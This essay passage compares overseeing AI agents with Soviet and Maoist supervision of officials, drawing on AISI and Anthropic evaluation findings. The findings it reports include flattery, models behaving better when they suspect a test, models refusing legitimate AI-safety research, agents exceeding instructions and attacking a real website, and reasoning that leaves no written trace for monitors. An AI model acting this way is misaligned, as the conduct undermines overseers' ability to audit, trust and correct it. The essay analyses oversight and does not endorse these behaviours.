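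Checking an agent's claim against its code is much easier than counting tanks in the Urals, because the code and the report are in the same place and nobody has to persuade a witness. A supervisor can catch this sort of falsehood with little effort, provided somebody checks.

Flattery is harder to catch, since the person it pleases has little reason to investigate. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper AISI released in April 2026, found that a model's tendency to flatter varied with how users phrased their input. The title suggests that a ruler could ask an agent how large the harvest was without mentioning a number. If he had already given his opinion, he could ask a fresh copy that had not heard it, which Stalin could not do with his colleagues. But a fresh copy would not help if engineers had trained every copy on material that included his opinions.

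Some agents refuse orders. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company to see if they would sabotage research on AI safety. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research.

Soviet subordinates usually responded to an unwelcome order by accepting it and doing something else. An open refusal is more useful to a superior, because he learns at once that the work will not happen and can decide what to do next. It can still be inconvenient, since these models were refusing research that an AI company might well want done. In the simulated security tasks, however, agents' refusal to go beyond the assignment protected outsiders. A ruler who trained his agents to obey everything would avoid the inconvenience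 but also remove that protection.

### What an inspection reveals

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. An audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way during the audit as it will in use. In December 2026 AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended (AISI 2026).

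Older models raised the possibility of a test much less often. In the 100 simulated tasks, Mythos 5 mentioned it in 2 per cent of samples, although it identified the purpose in 45 per cent when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards. The 96 and 2 per cent figures come from separate reports and may not be strictly comparable, but the newer Claude models also suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 in the same simulated tasks.

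The 96 per cent does not measure how much behaviour changed, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. Two other results come closer.

In one of the tasks with a tempting shortcut, peralice added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a single task, and peralice had picked the line because it seemed the most revealing.

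The other result comes from Anthropic's own audit, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its written output. According to cheema (2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*), a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

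It is therefore unclear why the newer models did so well in the simulated security tasks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Both could have contributed. Until someone separates the two effects, Opus 5.5's result of zero is weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks.

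An AI agent that behaves better when it recognises a test is like the villagers of 1958 who moved ripe plants from many fields into one before inspectors came. In both cases the inspector sees something better than usual and may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Unannounced visits are a good remedy for staged harvests, because villagers need warning and time to prepare, but they would not be enough for an agent that can recognise a test from small oddities in the material it is given.

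The villagers also knew which field was fake, whereas an AI agent can be wrong in either direction about what is real. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to behave better, but one that thinks the people it is dealing with are simulated may behave worse, because it sees no harm in what it does. Mythos 5 wrongly believed that real people were simulated, a mistake no cadre made when starving a village.

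Testers also have advantages that Mao's investigators lacked. They can run the same task a hundred times, change one line and compare the results, as peralice did. Mao could not send an announced party and a secret one to the same commune and have both find it in the same condition. Testers can also look inside the model for signs of suspicion.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested might help its supervisor if it carried over into daily work. An agent that could never tell a test from a real assignment, and behaved well whenever it was unsure, would behave well nearly all the time. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models state, in real use, that they are in a simulation. These models may be careful if they mistake the work for a test, or careless if they assume their actions have no real effects.

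### Copies and their records

Copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same way. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Four human officials might have made different mistakes, and one of them might have questioned the task.

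The copies do not always behave alike, however. Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, a supervisor who examined 20 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once and could then correct every copy, whereas Stalin would have had to catch each dishonest manager separately. For a fault with a rate of 0.3 per cent, like Mythos 5.1's in the simulated tasks, a supervisor would need to examine about 1,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Both calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in the sample as it does elsewhere.

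Agents can also leave a complete record of what they did, whereas Stalin's telephone calls are lost. AISI learned from Mythos 5's written reasoning that it had called its targets simulated. But agents may be writing down a smaller share of their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A record of every action would still show what such an agent did, but it could reveal much less about why.

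### From the laboratory to a government

Evidence from tests and evidence from use have different biases. AISI's and Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises where breaking into systems was the assignment and the usual safeguards were off, so they probably exaggerate how often an agent would do such things in an office. The newer models' clean results could understate it if the models recognised the test. OpenAI's completion rates and its two disobedient coding agents come from daily work, but the people in charge were experts at the company that built the agents. They could choose which tasks to hand over, and much of the work was software they could check by running it.

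Neither kind of evidence shows how a state run by AI agents would work. An agent in a farm ministry would get some of its figures from people who had reasons to hide grain, and it might not see the results of its decisions until the next harvest. It would have to deal with agents whose orders conflicted with its own for years instead of hours. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know when an agent had failed because they needed the code to work, but a ruler might not want to know, as Mao showed at Lushan.
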